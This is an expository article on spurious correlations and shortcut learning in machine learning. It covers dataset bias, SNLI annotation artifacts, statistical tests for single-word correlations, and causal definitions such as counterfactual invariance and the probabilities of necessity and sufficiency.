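# Correlations in the Dataset and Correlations in the Task: Telling Machine Learning Bias from Relevant Context

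## Datasets, tasks and the correlations that belong to only one of them

Machine learning systems learn their rules from examples. A classifier, for instance, assigns each input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, to one of a fixed set of labels. Developers collect a dataset of correctly labeled examples, and a training algorithm searches for a rule that fits them, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. The dataset stands in for a task, which is the problem the developers want to solve, including every input on which the system should be right.

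A dataset is an imperfect stand-in for the task. Photographers prefer certain settings and hired writers fall into habits, so a feature can go with a label in the dataset but not in the task, which makes the link a dataset correlation. A model that relies on such a correlation does well on data like its training data and fails elsewhere, which is one of the things researchers mean by bias. In the dataset itself, these correlations look the same as task-relevant context, which is real evidence about the right answer. The surroundings of the main object often provide such context, so removing them all would be a poor remedy.

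### Training and testing on the same kind of data

A training algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a classifier to lower its average error on the examples. For *n* examples, with inputs *x* and labels *y*, it seeks a rule *f* that makes this quantity small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Here ℓ is a penalty that grows as the answer gets worse. The formula has no term for why a feature predicts the label, so a model can lower the sum by using the outline of an animal or the colour of the ground it stands on. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) complain in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that machines trained this way end up "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data".

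Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have limited control over which one the algorithm finds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), calls a problem underspecified when several features would each allow a perfect training score. Models then tend to use the simplest of these features. In one set of experiments described in the textbook, networks preferred colour to size, size to shape, and shape to orientation.

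Developers usually check a trained classifier with an in-distribution test, measuring its accuracy on a random part of the dataset that they set aside before training. This test can show that a model has merely memorised its training examples, but it cannot detect the model's reliance on a dataset correlation, because a random split leaves the correlation in both parts.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. At least three rules solve this dataset: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three pass an in-distribution test, so a high score doesn't show which one the network has learned. When the researchers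 moved the objects around, accuracy fell to random guessing, which showed that the network had learned position. People would normally classify by shape, but nothing in the training pictures conveys that preference.

Random splitting can even destroy information that would help distinguish unwanted correlations from task-relevant ones. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The original data came from different writers under different conditions, and its compilers shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. After the shuffle, no one can tell which patterns hold for every writer and which for only a few. Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping the sources separate and favouring correlations that are the same in all of them. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of the method on text,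 explains that this works only if the unwanted correlations vary between sources while the task-relevant ones stay fixed. For example, if cows stand on grass equally often in every source, comparing the sources won't show that the grass is irrelevant to identifying cows.

An in-distribution test can miss many of the errors a classifier will make in new settings. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained a classifier on animal pictures from camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild, at ten sites. It misclassified 19% of new pictures from the same sites and 41% of pictures from sites it had never seen. The scenery probably explains part of this gap but can hardly explain all of it. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at unfamiliar sites was still more than double.

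Text has the same problem, and much of the evidence about it comes from natural language inference (NLI). The task is to decide whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or leaves it open, which is labelled neutral. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." This entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", and leaves open "Some puppies are running to catch a stick".

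Their dataset, SNLI, holds about 570,000 such pairs. Roughly 2,500 paid workers read photo captions and wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. Bowman and colleagues made sure that no caption appeared in both the training and the test set, which guards against memorised premises. But the same pool of workers wrote the hypotheses in both sets, following the same instructions. If many workers, asked for a false caption, moved the scene indoors, the word "couch" would predict contradiction in both sets, and a model that had learned this correlation would score well without comparing the two sentences.

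### Cows, camels and grass

The standard illustration is a thought experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues. Most pictures of cows show pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, so a network learns to sort landscapes instead of animals. They took the idea from Beery and colleagues, who had shown that a commercial image-tagging service recognised a cow on an alpine pasture with 99% confidence but left "cow" out of its top five labels for cows on a beach. Neither group trained a classifier to tell cows from camels, though later papers sometimes cite the story as an experiment. Because the example is hypothetical, made-up numbers do no harm here, and they show something that the story alone does not.

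In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 cow photographs and 1,000 camel photographs, grass appears behind 950 of the cows and 50 of the camels, so it favours cow by 19 to 1. Some of the photographs are blurred, and a humped smudge appears in 20% of the camel photographs and 10% of the cow photographs, so it favours camel by 2 to 1. We assume that the two clues are independent given the animal, meaning that within each species the smudge is as common in photographs with grass as in those without.

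What should a classifier answer for a smudge on grass? In the dataset, 95 cows and 10 camels fit that description. The probability of cow is 95/105, or 19/21, about 90%. The same result comes from multiplying odds of cow against camel:

1/1 (equally common) × 19/1 (grass) × 1/2 (smudge) = 19/2

Now suppose the task is one in which background has nothing to do with the animal, and half of each species stands on grass. Fifty cows and 100 camels fit the description, so the right answer is camel, with probability 2/3. A classifier that still uses the dataset's grass statistics outputs cow at 90%, and it is wrong about two such photographs in three. Its arithmetic is still correct, but the dataset's figure of 19 to 1 does not hold in this task.

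Grass matters less when the photograph is sharp. If the visible shape favours camel by 1,000 to 1, adding the dataset's grass statistics reduces the odds to 1,000 to 19, which puts camel at about 98%. Ignoring the grass would give 99.9%, so the misleading clue lowers confidence by less than two percentage points and doesn't change the answer. Grass overturns the shape only where the shape favours camel by less than 19 to 1, so the errors occur mostly when the animal is blurred, distant or half-hidden. A test set of sharp, close-up photographs would therefore reveal almost none of the classifier's errors.

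So whether the grass is evidence or a source of error depends on the task and on how strong the other evidence is. If the task is to sort photographs from a region where camels seldom leave the desert, the 19-to-1 figure may also hold for the task, in which case 90% for cow is correct. Removing the background from that system would make it worse, because it would label every smudge on grass a camel and be wrong 95 times in 105. People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues note that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, though their judgements suffer much less than a network's when those surroundings are missing.

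Real networks may do worse than this calculation suggests, because it assumes a classifier that gives each clue its proper weight, and training does not guarantee that. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a network that only has to separate the classes may use any feature that is sufficient and ignore the rest. A network that had learned only to detect grass would output "cow" at 95% even for a perfectly clear image of a camel on a lawn.

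### From dataset bias to shortcut learning

Concern about such failures became prominent in computer vision with *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011). The paper begins with a game called "Name That Dataset", in which Torralba and Efros trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of twelve popular collections to identify which collection a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. Legitimate differences in subject matter partly explain this, since some collections favoured street scenes and others single objects. But when they repeated the exercise with only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, the classifier still reached 61%, against a chance rate of 20%.

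In a more telling experiment, Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested every classifier on all six. The mean average precision, out of 100, was 53.4 when the training and test pictures came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they came from different ones. Each dataset counts equally in both means, so the drop cannot come from some test sets being harder than others. Torralba and Efros suspected several causes, including the choice of scenes, photographers' habits, inconsistent labels, and too narrow a sample of pictures without the object. Their example of the last cause resembles the cow on grass. Boats nearly always appear on water, so a classifier can learn to detect the water instead of the boat unless the dataset also contains many pictures of rivers, lakes and seas without boats. They also conceded that it makes little sense to call a representation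 of the visual world unbiased without specifying the observer and the task.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three larger, modern collections drawn from the web, and a neural network named the right collection for 84.7% of new images, against 33.3% by chance. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attributed much of this result to image resolution, which differs between the collections and leaves faint traces when software resizes every picture to a common format. They gave three trained networks meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size typical of one collection, and the networks assigned between 75% and 83% of the textures to that collection. They also grouped the collections' own images by content, without using the collections' names, and the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time.

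This result shows that a dataset can carry a strong, learnable signature that has little to do with what its pictures depict. It does not prove that the contents are alike, since a simple classifier trained on the same content features still reached 67%. The test on cars is better evidence of harm because it measures errors on a task people wanted done.

Geirhos and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut learning" to unite failures that different fields had described separately. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They also apply the term to animals, such as rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but turned out to be smelling the paint.

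### Three claims that need separate evidence

A charge of bias in this sense contains three claims. The first is that the dataset contains the correlation, as when grass appears more often with cows than with camels in the collected photographs. The second is that the trained model relies on the correlation, so changing the grass can change its answer. The third is that the task does not justify this reliance, because in the task grass is no evidence of a cow, or much weaker evidence than it is in the dataset.

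Researchers often prove one of these and write as if they had proved all three. Counting backgrounds in a dataset shows whether the correlation exists, but a model trained on sharp pictures may hardly use it. Swapping backgrounds can show that a model relies on grass, but relying on the background can be correct, as it is for the desert region's classifier, which would also react to the swap.

It is hardest to establish which correlations the task warrants using, because the dataset alone does not determine this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, discusses a classifier that sorts birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The water in the background is relevant if the aim is to classify birds by habitat, but not if the aim is to classify them by their own characteristics. The survey also separates correlations that arise in sampling, such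 as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures, from those already present in the world. A more representative sample would remove the signature's correlation with the label but not the water's, since waterbirds spend more time on water.

Someone therefore has to say what the system is for. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers on spurious correlations and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers more often objected that a correlation was irrelevant to the task, that it would not hold on new data, that a person would not use it, or that using it would do harm. One of these objections can apply when another does not. For example, grass may keep predicting cows in next year's photographs even though the developer never meant the system to use it.

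### Bias against groups of people

In public debate, "bias" usually means unfair treatment of groups of people, but it can also mean that a dataset is unrepresentative. Liu and He separate the two senses with the example of a dataset of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but very unrepresentative of the visual world. Similarly, mistaking a camel for a cow is an error that harms no one.

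Dataset correlations can produce unfairness. Geirhos and colleagues cite a hiring tool that Amazon trained on past human decisions. Gender predicted those decisions, and removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from other details, such as the name of an all-women college. The researchers add that shortcuts explain some unfair algorithmic decisions, but not all. People may not want a model to repeat a pattern even when it is accurate about the world. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that researchers often call such patterns historical biases. For example, if lenders refused a group of people for decades, even a perfectly representative sample of their decisions will include those refusals.

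## Defining spurious correlations by statistics

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and they are linked by chance or by a third variable that influences both. Bell and Wang trace how machine learning researchers have moved away from that usage. One bold replacement ignores causes and looks only at how often each label occurs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that every correlation between a single word and a label in a language understanding dataset is spurious. If they are right, researchers can identify these correlations by counting words, without judging each one.

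### Why a single word should not predict the label

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the idea with sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text such as a film review is positive or negative. The word "amazing" sounds positive, but a reviewer can write "far from amazing" or use the word sarcastically about a hole in the plot. Negation, metaphor and sarcasm can reverse any word, and competent speakers take them into account. On this view, a model that links "amazing" with praise has learned about reviewers' habits but nothing about how words combine into meaning.

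The formal definition covers any yes-or-no feature of an input. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* stand for the presence of word *i* in a text, and let the label *y* take one of two values. A dataset or task is a competency problem if, for every word,

$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2}$$

In other words, both labels are equally likely for a text that contains the word. With three labels, as in natural language inference, each has a probability of 1/3. Eisenstein (2022) points out in *Informativeness and Invariance* that one could instead require each word to be statistically independent of the label, which also works for datasets with unequal numbers of each label.

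Such a problem can still have a perfect solution. One example is a set of four short reviews, modelled on a toy dataset in Schwartz and Stanovsky's *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022). "Truly amazing" and "hardly awful" are positive, while "truly awful" and "hardly amazing" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label, but the two words in a review together determine it.

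However, the argument from negation does not fully justify the formula. If context can reverse any word, then no word guarantees a label, but the formula makes the much stronger claim that reversals are exactly as common as ordinary uses. If nine in ten reviews that contain "amazing" are positive, the word is good evidence even though it sometimes misleads. Gardner and colleagues do not dispute this. They introduce the formula as an assumption about language understanding problems and defend it as a condition that a proper test should meet. Eisenstein adds a practical motive, since negation is more frequent in some collections of text than in others, and a model that relies on its being rare may fail elsewhere.

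### How a biased collector creates a correlation

Few real datasets meet this condition, and Gardner and colleagues explain why with a simple model of data collection. The model starts with a pool of reviews in which the condition holds, so half the reviews containing "amazing" are positive. A collector draws reviews one at a time. If a negative review contains "amazing", the collector rejects it with probability *r* and draws again. Every review the collector doesn't reject goes into the dataset.

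Let *f* be the share of reviews in the stock that contain the word, and let *A* be the probability that the next review to enter the dataset is positive and contains it. This can happen in two ways. The first draw may be such a review, which has probability *f*/2. Or the collector may reject the first draw, which has probability *fr*/2, and start again with the same chance *A* as before. So

$$A = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}A, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad A = \frac{f}{2 - fr}$$

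Let *B* be the probability that the next review to enter contains the word at all, whatever its label. The collector keeps a positive one every time and a negative one with probability 1 − *r*, so

$$B = \frac{f}{2} + \frac{f(1-r)}{2} + \frac{fr}{2}B, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad B = \frac{f(2-r)}{2 - fr}$$

Dividing *A* by *B* gives the share of positive reviews among those in the dataset that contain "amazing":

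$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The frequency *f* cancels out, so the result is the same for common and rare words. For example, if the collector sees 100 positive and 100 negative reviews with the word and *r* is 0.1, the collector rejects ten of the negative ones, and the positive share is 100/190, or about 0.526. The share is 2/3 when *r* is 0.5, and 1 when the collector rejects every negative review with the word.

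Gardner and colleagues' model, in which people reject examples, is meant to approximate the outcome of writers' habits, not to describe how people actually build datasets. The hired writers behind the SNLI inference dataset, for example, never thought of most of the sentences they could have written. The model covers one word and one direction of bias at a time.

It also shows why collecting more data does not help. Suppose the dataset contains *n* reviews with the word. The observed positive share varies by chance around 1/(2 − *r*), with a standard deviation of

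$$\frac{\sqrt{1-r}}{(2-r)\sqrt{n}}$$

(*Competency Problems* squares one term too many in its variance formula, but the error does not affect the argument.) As *n* grows, this random variation shrinks towards zero and the observed share approaches 1/(2 − *r*). Collecting more reviews does not bring the share back to 1/2, because each new batch goes through the same biased process. An in-distribution test set has the same bias, so it cannot reveal the problem.

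Adding more collectors can weaken spurious correlations. If one person avoids "amazing" in negative reviews and another avoids it in positive ones, their habits partly cancel. Gardner and colleagues expect this to work only where people's habits are unrelated. Ordinary usage and shared instructions, such as those given to SNLI's writers, lead people to similar habits.

### Telling bias from chance

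An uneven split can also arise by luck, especially for a rare word. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply a standard test for proportions. They start from the hypothesis that *r* is zero and compute

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

where *p̂* is the observed share of the label among texts with the word and *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share expected without bias, 1/2 for two labels. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so *z* measures how many such deviations separate the observed share from an even split. When *p̂* equals its expected value, 1/(2 − *r*), the expression reduces to

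$$z = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{r}{2-r}$$

For a collector who rejects one in ten of the negative reviews, this gives the following values.

| Reviews containing the word | Expected positive share | Typical chance deviation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.050 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.526 | 0.016 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.526 | 0.005 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.526 | 0.002 | 16.6 |

With 100 reviews, the excess of 2.6 percentage points is about half the size of an ordinary chance fluctuation, so no one could detect it. With 10,000 reviews, chance is hardly a credible explanation for the excess. The second column stays the same throughout, so a larger dataset makes the bias detectable without making it larger.

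The literature sometimes confuses the strength of a correlation with its statistical significance. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) credits Gardner and colleagues with showing that spurious correlations become more pronounced as datasets grow. The derivation in their paper, *Competency Problems*, supports only the weaker claim that more of the deviations become statistically significant. However, the abstract can be read as making the stronger claim, since it says that realistic datasets "will increasingly deviate from competency problems as dataset size increases".

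Part of the problem is that Gardner and colleagues call any word an "artifact" if its observed share differs significantly from an even split. By that definition, the same collector with the same habit produces an artifact in a large dataset but not in a small one. They report that a random 24% sample of SNLI contains many fewer artifacts than the whole dataset. This follows from the formula, because cutting the data to 24% roughly halves every *z*, though the writers' habits are unchanged. Artifact counts are therefore a poor way to compare the bias of two datasets unless the datasets are about the same size. The test can also miss a severe bias in a small dataset. If the collector rejects half of the negative reviews, two thirds of the reviews containing the word will be positive, but with 20 such reviews *z* is only about 1.5.

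### The words that fail the test in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on all of the roughly 28,000 different words in SNLI, with *p*<sub>0</sub> set to 1/3 because the dataset has three labels. With that many tests at the usual 1% level, about 280 unbiased words would fail by chance for any one label. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, here 0.01 by 28,000. A word then needs a *z* of about 5 to fail.

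Common words reach that threshold with a much smaller share of one label than rare words do. A word that occurs 100 times fails the test only if about 57% of its occurrences carry the same label. For a word that occurs 10,000 times, just under 36% is enough.

A great many words failed even this strict test. "Nobody", "no", "cat" and "sleeping" are associated with contradiction, "outdoors", "person" and "animal" with entailment, and "first", "competition" and "vacation" with neutral. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) report that "nobody" appears in 2,368 training examples labelled contradiction and 13 with another label, which corresponds to a *z* of about 68. Under the collector model, with equal rejection for the two other labels, this imbalance would require an *r* of 0.997.

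These deviations must come almost entirely from the hypotheses, because every caption has one hypothesis of each kind and so the caption's words appear about equally often under all three labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) explains some of the words by the easy strategies available to hurried writers. A claim that someone is sleeping contradicts a caption about almost any activity, and "cat" probably became common because so many of the photographs show dogs.

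Gururangan and colleagues had found such words with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label co-occur with how often they would if they were unrelated. When all labels are equally common, ranking words by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by *p̂*. A word that appears only once then gets the highest possible score, so PMI needs some correction for rare words, and Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts. The *z*-test takes frequency into account directly, and it also picks up common words with a mild imbalance, which a PMI ranking tends to miss. The two words with the highest *z* for neutral are "for" and "to", probably because writers often made a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, as in "to catch a stick".

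Language models, like human writers, can have writing habits that correlate words with labels. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that some single words in inference datasets written by language models predict one label at least 80% of the time.

### Whether trained models use these words

This shows that the dataset contains the correlations. To test whether models rely on them, Gardner and colleagues used two language models, one trained on SNLI and the other on RTE, an older inference dataset with about a hundredth as much data. They gave each model a single word, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise. They then averaged the probability that the model assigned to a chosen label. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest, leaving out words that appeared fewer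 than 20 times.

On SNLI, the high-*z* words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, they raised it by 2.2 points for entailment. Gardner and colleagues think dataset size probably explains the difference, which is plausible, but the two probes also used different model architectures, RoBERTa for RTE and ALBERT for SNLI.

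They warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the same word inside a sentence. Anyone who knew SNLI and saw only the word "nobody" should guess contradiction. A model could make the same guess and still change it after seeing a full pair of sentences, just as a clear view of a camel can outweigh the grass behind it.

Serrano and colleagues avoided the problem by using ordinary test examples. They took the 50 words most strongly associated with each SNLI label, excluding very common function words, and collected the test examples that contain at least one of them. They compared a model's accuracy on examples that have the label associated with the word to its accuracy on examples that have a different label. A model unaffected by these words should make errors at the same rate in both groups. Three models trained on SNLI were more accurate on the first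 group, and the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was at most 2.2 × 10<sup>−23</sup>.

This is better evidence of reliance than the one-word probe, though such a tiny probability depends on the number of examples as well as the size of the gap. The comparison also does not fully isolate the effect of the words, because examples with unusual labels may be harder for other reasons. Serrano and colleagues suspect that some have lower quality.

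### "Amazing" in film reviews

The definition assumes, rather than shows, that a model *should* avoid these words. The assumption is fairly easy to accept for inference, because whether one sentence follows from another depends on how the two are related, and "nobody" can appear in either sentence under any label. Serrano and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Competency Problems*, apply the argument only to inference and to detecting duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial.

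The word "favorite" is strongly associated with the neutral label in SNLI. Serrano and colleagues see nothing in the task of inference that would favour this label, but they note that SNLI's premises describe photographs, which don't show what people prefer. A hypothesis about somebody's favourite toy will therefore usually be neither entailed nor contradicted. The correlation belongs to the dataset if the task is inference in general, but it may be sound evidence if the task is inference from photo captions.

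Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a film review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive, and that using this correlation helps if the goal is to classify reviews accurately. But they call the word "a red herring" if the goal is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

A model can score very differently on these two goals. Suppose 900 of 1,000 reviews containing "amazing" are positive, and a crude model labels all of them positive. It would be right 90% of the time on further reviews from the same website, but only half the time, no better than guessing, on a test set where half the reviews are negative and use "amazing" sarcastically or with a negation. Both scores are valid, since the first measures how well the model sorts the reviews that people actually write and the second measures whether it can interpret the word in context.

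The definition therefore presupposes a choice of task. Schwartz and Stanovsky list it alongside two other common definitions. Some researchers call a correlation spurious if there is no apparent reason for it. The correlation for "amazing" is not spurious in this sense, since the word expresses approval. Others call a correlation spurious if it fails to hold in new contexts. The correlation for "amazing" could count either way under that definition, because the word works in most reviews but misleads under negation or sarcasm. It is definitely spurious only under the rule that every single-word correlation is.

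Gardner and colleagues make an exception for some correlations in grammar. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" modifies the verb, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies the noun. They tested whether the verb and preposition together predict which one the phrase modifies, and they say in a footnote that some of the strongest correlations are not artifacts. After "have", for example, a phrase with "of" almost always modifies the noun, because English rarely allows it to modify the verb. The exception is reasonable, but it rests on knowledge of English grammar, which is not part of the *z*-test.

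The purely statistical definition is still in use. Ravuru and Srivastava call a correlation spurious whenever an attribute changes the probability of a label. Their automated search for such attributes found ten word features in each of two sentiment datasets, with odds ratios averaging about 5. All twenty are spurious by this definition. Yet they explain that sentiment words correlate with the label "because they are what the task measures", unlike negation in inference, which they regard as logically independent of the answer. The explanation is sensible, but it relies on the meaning of the task, which their definition leaves out.

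Refining the test would not show whether a correlation comes from the task or from how the data were collected. If 52.6% of the reviews containing "amazing" are positive, a biased collector may have started with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews containing the word and discarded a tenth of the negative ones. Or a careful collector may have drawn a fair sample from a world in which reviewers use the word that way. The counts and *z* are the same in both cases. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a study of judgements of quality, notes that the same is true of its own data, where no statistic computed from the text, the feature and the label can show whether an association reflects quality or only how the examples were selected. Eisenstein likewise concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task and of what causes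 the label.

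## Defining spurious correlations by cause and effect

Causal definitions of a spurious correlation are based on what would happen to the correct label if someone changed one feature of an example and left the rest alone. In a set of restaurant reviews, for example, both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative. Eisenstein uses such edits to show a difference between the two words that word counts miss.

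### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a test that developers already use. They change a part of the input that should not matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and check whether the model's answer changes. Let *Z* be the aspect that should not matter, and let *X*(*z*) be the text that would have existed if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if, for all values *z* and *z′*,

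$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

This is a requirement on the model. The usual reason for imposing it is that changing *Z* would not change the correct label either. Eisenstein uses the term for this property of the label.

A feature that has no effect on the label can still predict it, and Veitch and colleagues describe two ways this happens. One is confounding, where a common cause influences both. People who review books may be more upbeat than people who review clothing, and book buyers may be more likely to mark reviews as helpful, so upbeat wording correlates with helpful votes. The other is selection. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, then genre predicts the rating within the dataset.

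Veitch and colleagues call an association "purely spurious" only when *Z* and the part of the text that *Z* does not influence together contain all the text's information about the label. Many associations fail this condition. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, and the detail makes it more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment must then ignore the detail as well. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a model discards this kind of information even when it is useful in every setting. Invariance therefore suits only features that have no effect on the label.

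### Restaurant reviews from a small grammar

Eisenstein constructs a toy world in which we know every cause. Each review consists of a food, a verb phrase that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza wasn't delicious." The verb and the adjective determine the sentiment, and the food has no influence on it. A grammar with fixed probabilities generates the reviews, beginning with a choice of food and sentiment:

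| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and measures how strongly pizza is associated with praise. With probability β<sub>+</sub>, a positive review combines a plain verb with a good adjective ("was delicious"); otherwise, it combines a negated verb with a bad one ("wasn't awful"). A negative review reads "was awful" with probability β<sub>−</sub> and "wasn't delicious" otherwise.

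For illustration, let α be 0.6, β<sub>+</sub> 0.9 and β<sub>−</sub> 0.7. Of 1,000 reviews, 500 are positive, and the words divide as follows.

| Word | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | Positive share | Effect of swapping the word for its opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pizza" | 400 | 100 | 80% | None |
| "wasn't" | 50 | 150 | 25% | Sentiment reverses |
| "delicious" | 450 | 150 | 75% | Sentiment reverses |

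All three words break the competency-problems rule that no single word should predict the label, but for different reasons. "Pizza" predicts praise because α is not zero, which means that these reviewers happen to like pizza. "Wasn't" predicts complaints because β<sub>+</sub> and β<sub>−</sub> differ, which means that negative reviews contain more negation. "Delicious" predicts praise because negation reverses it too rarely to cancel its ordinary meaning. The share of reviews containing "delicious" that are positive is β<sub>+</sub>/(β<sub>+</sub> + 1 − β<sub>−</sub>), which is one half only if β<sub>+</sub> equals 1 − β<sub>−</sub>. "Pizza" is the best single clue to a positive review, although it is the only one of the three words that has no effect on the label.

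A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If α is zero and both βs are one half, every word in the table appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so no single word is correlated with the label. But changing the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment every time, so a model that ignored both words could only guess.

Datasets like this are unlikely to occur naturally. Suppose that 90% of positive reviews don't negate the verb. "Delicious" then stops predicting the label only if 90% of negative reviews say "wasn't delicious". But in that dataset, reviews containing "wasn't" are negative 90% of the time, so removing one correlation has strengthened another. Eisenstein expects perfect balance to be extremely rare in a larger grammar, and would remove only the correlations of words like "pizza", which predict the label without affecting it.

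The argument for singling out these correlations is that they are the least likely to last. In a town that prefers sushi, α might be −0.6, and only 20% of the reviews that mention pizza would be positive. "Delicious" would become an insult only if English changed. But the βs are frequencies too, so a model that uses "delicious" alone could also fail if they change. The rule that combines the verb with the adjective gives the right answer whatever the frequencies are.

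### Necessary features and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn this contrast between words into two measurements, which they borrow from the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let *Y* be the correct label of an example, *W* one of its features and *C* everything else in it. Write *Y<sub>w</sub>* for the label that the example would have if someone set *W* to the value *w*, and *Y*<sub>¬*w*</sub> for its label if something else stood there instead. The probability of necessity is

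$$PN = P\big(Y_{\neg w} \neq y \mid W = w,\ C = c,\ Y = y\big)$$

This formula applies to an example that has both the feature and the label *y*. It gives the chance that the label would change if a random alternative that fits the context replaced the feature. The probability of sufficiency is

$$PS = P\big(Y_{w} = y \mid W \neq w,\ C = c,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example that has neither the feature nor the label would produce the label. Averaging over contexts gives one value of each probability for the whole task. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can modify nearly any word.

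A director's name is usually neither necessary nor sufficient for a review's sentiment. "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other name, and adding Spielberg's name to a bad review doesn't make it a good one. But names can matter. If a review says only that a film is on the level of *Titanic*, the judgement depends on the title.

The word "not" behaves differently in natural language inference. Joshi and colleagues give the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", which contradicts it. Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary here. But if the premise is that a woman was happy, a hypothesis in which she angrily remarks that something "will not work" contradicts it with or without "not", so the word is unnecessary in that example.

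The word "not" is also insufficient to make a hypothesis a contradiction. The caption about two dogs running through a field entails that there are animals outdoors, so negating that hypothesis produces a contradiction. But the hypothesis that some puppies are running to catch a stick is neutral, and it stays neutral when negated. If all entailed hypotheses behaved like the first and all neutral ones like the second, and the two were equally common, the probability of sufficiency would be one half.

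Word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise, is a subtler case. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Joshi and colleagues replace one word of the hypothesis at a time. Replacing "actor" with "teacher", "paid" with "liked" or "doctor" with "guard" changes the answer to neutral, and only changing "The actor" to "An actor" preserves the entailment. They conclude that overlap is highly necessary for entailment. It is not sufficient, since "The doctor paid the actor" uses the same words as the original hypothesis but does not follow from the premise.

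These measurements distinguish features a model should ignore from features it should use together with others. A model's answer should not depend on who directed the film, but it should often change when "not" is removed. Using "not" is a mistake only if the model ignores the rest of the sentence. Joshi and colleagues found a corresponding difference inside a trained model. Erasing information about word overlap from its internal representation sharply reduced its accuracy on unusual examples, such as non-entailed pairs with high overlap, while erasing information about an irrelevant punctuation mark reduced it only slightly.

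Veitch and colleagues, by contrast, chose negation as the feature that should not affect a model's outputs in MNLI, an inference dataset that covers several genres of text. Negation can change the correct label, so a model that ignored it completely would inevitably make some mistakes. Their training method still raised accuracy considerably on the combinations of label and negation where an ordinary model did worst. This was possible because the method penalised the model only when its outputs varied with negation among examples with the same correct label. A model that is always right would therefore incur no penalty, even if it used negation to reach its answers.

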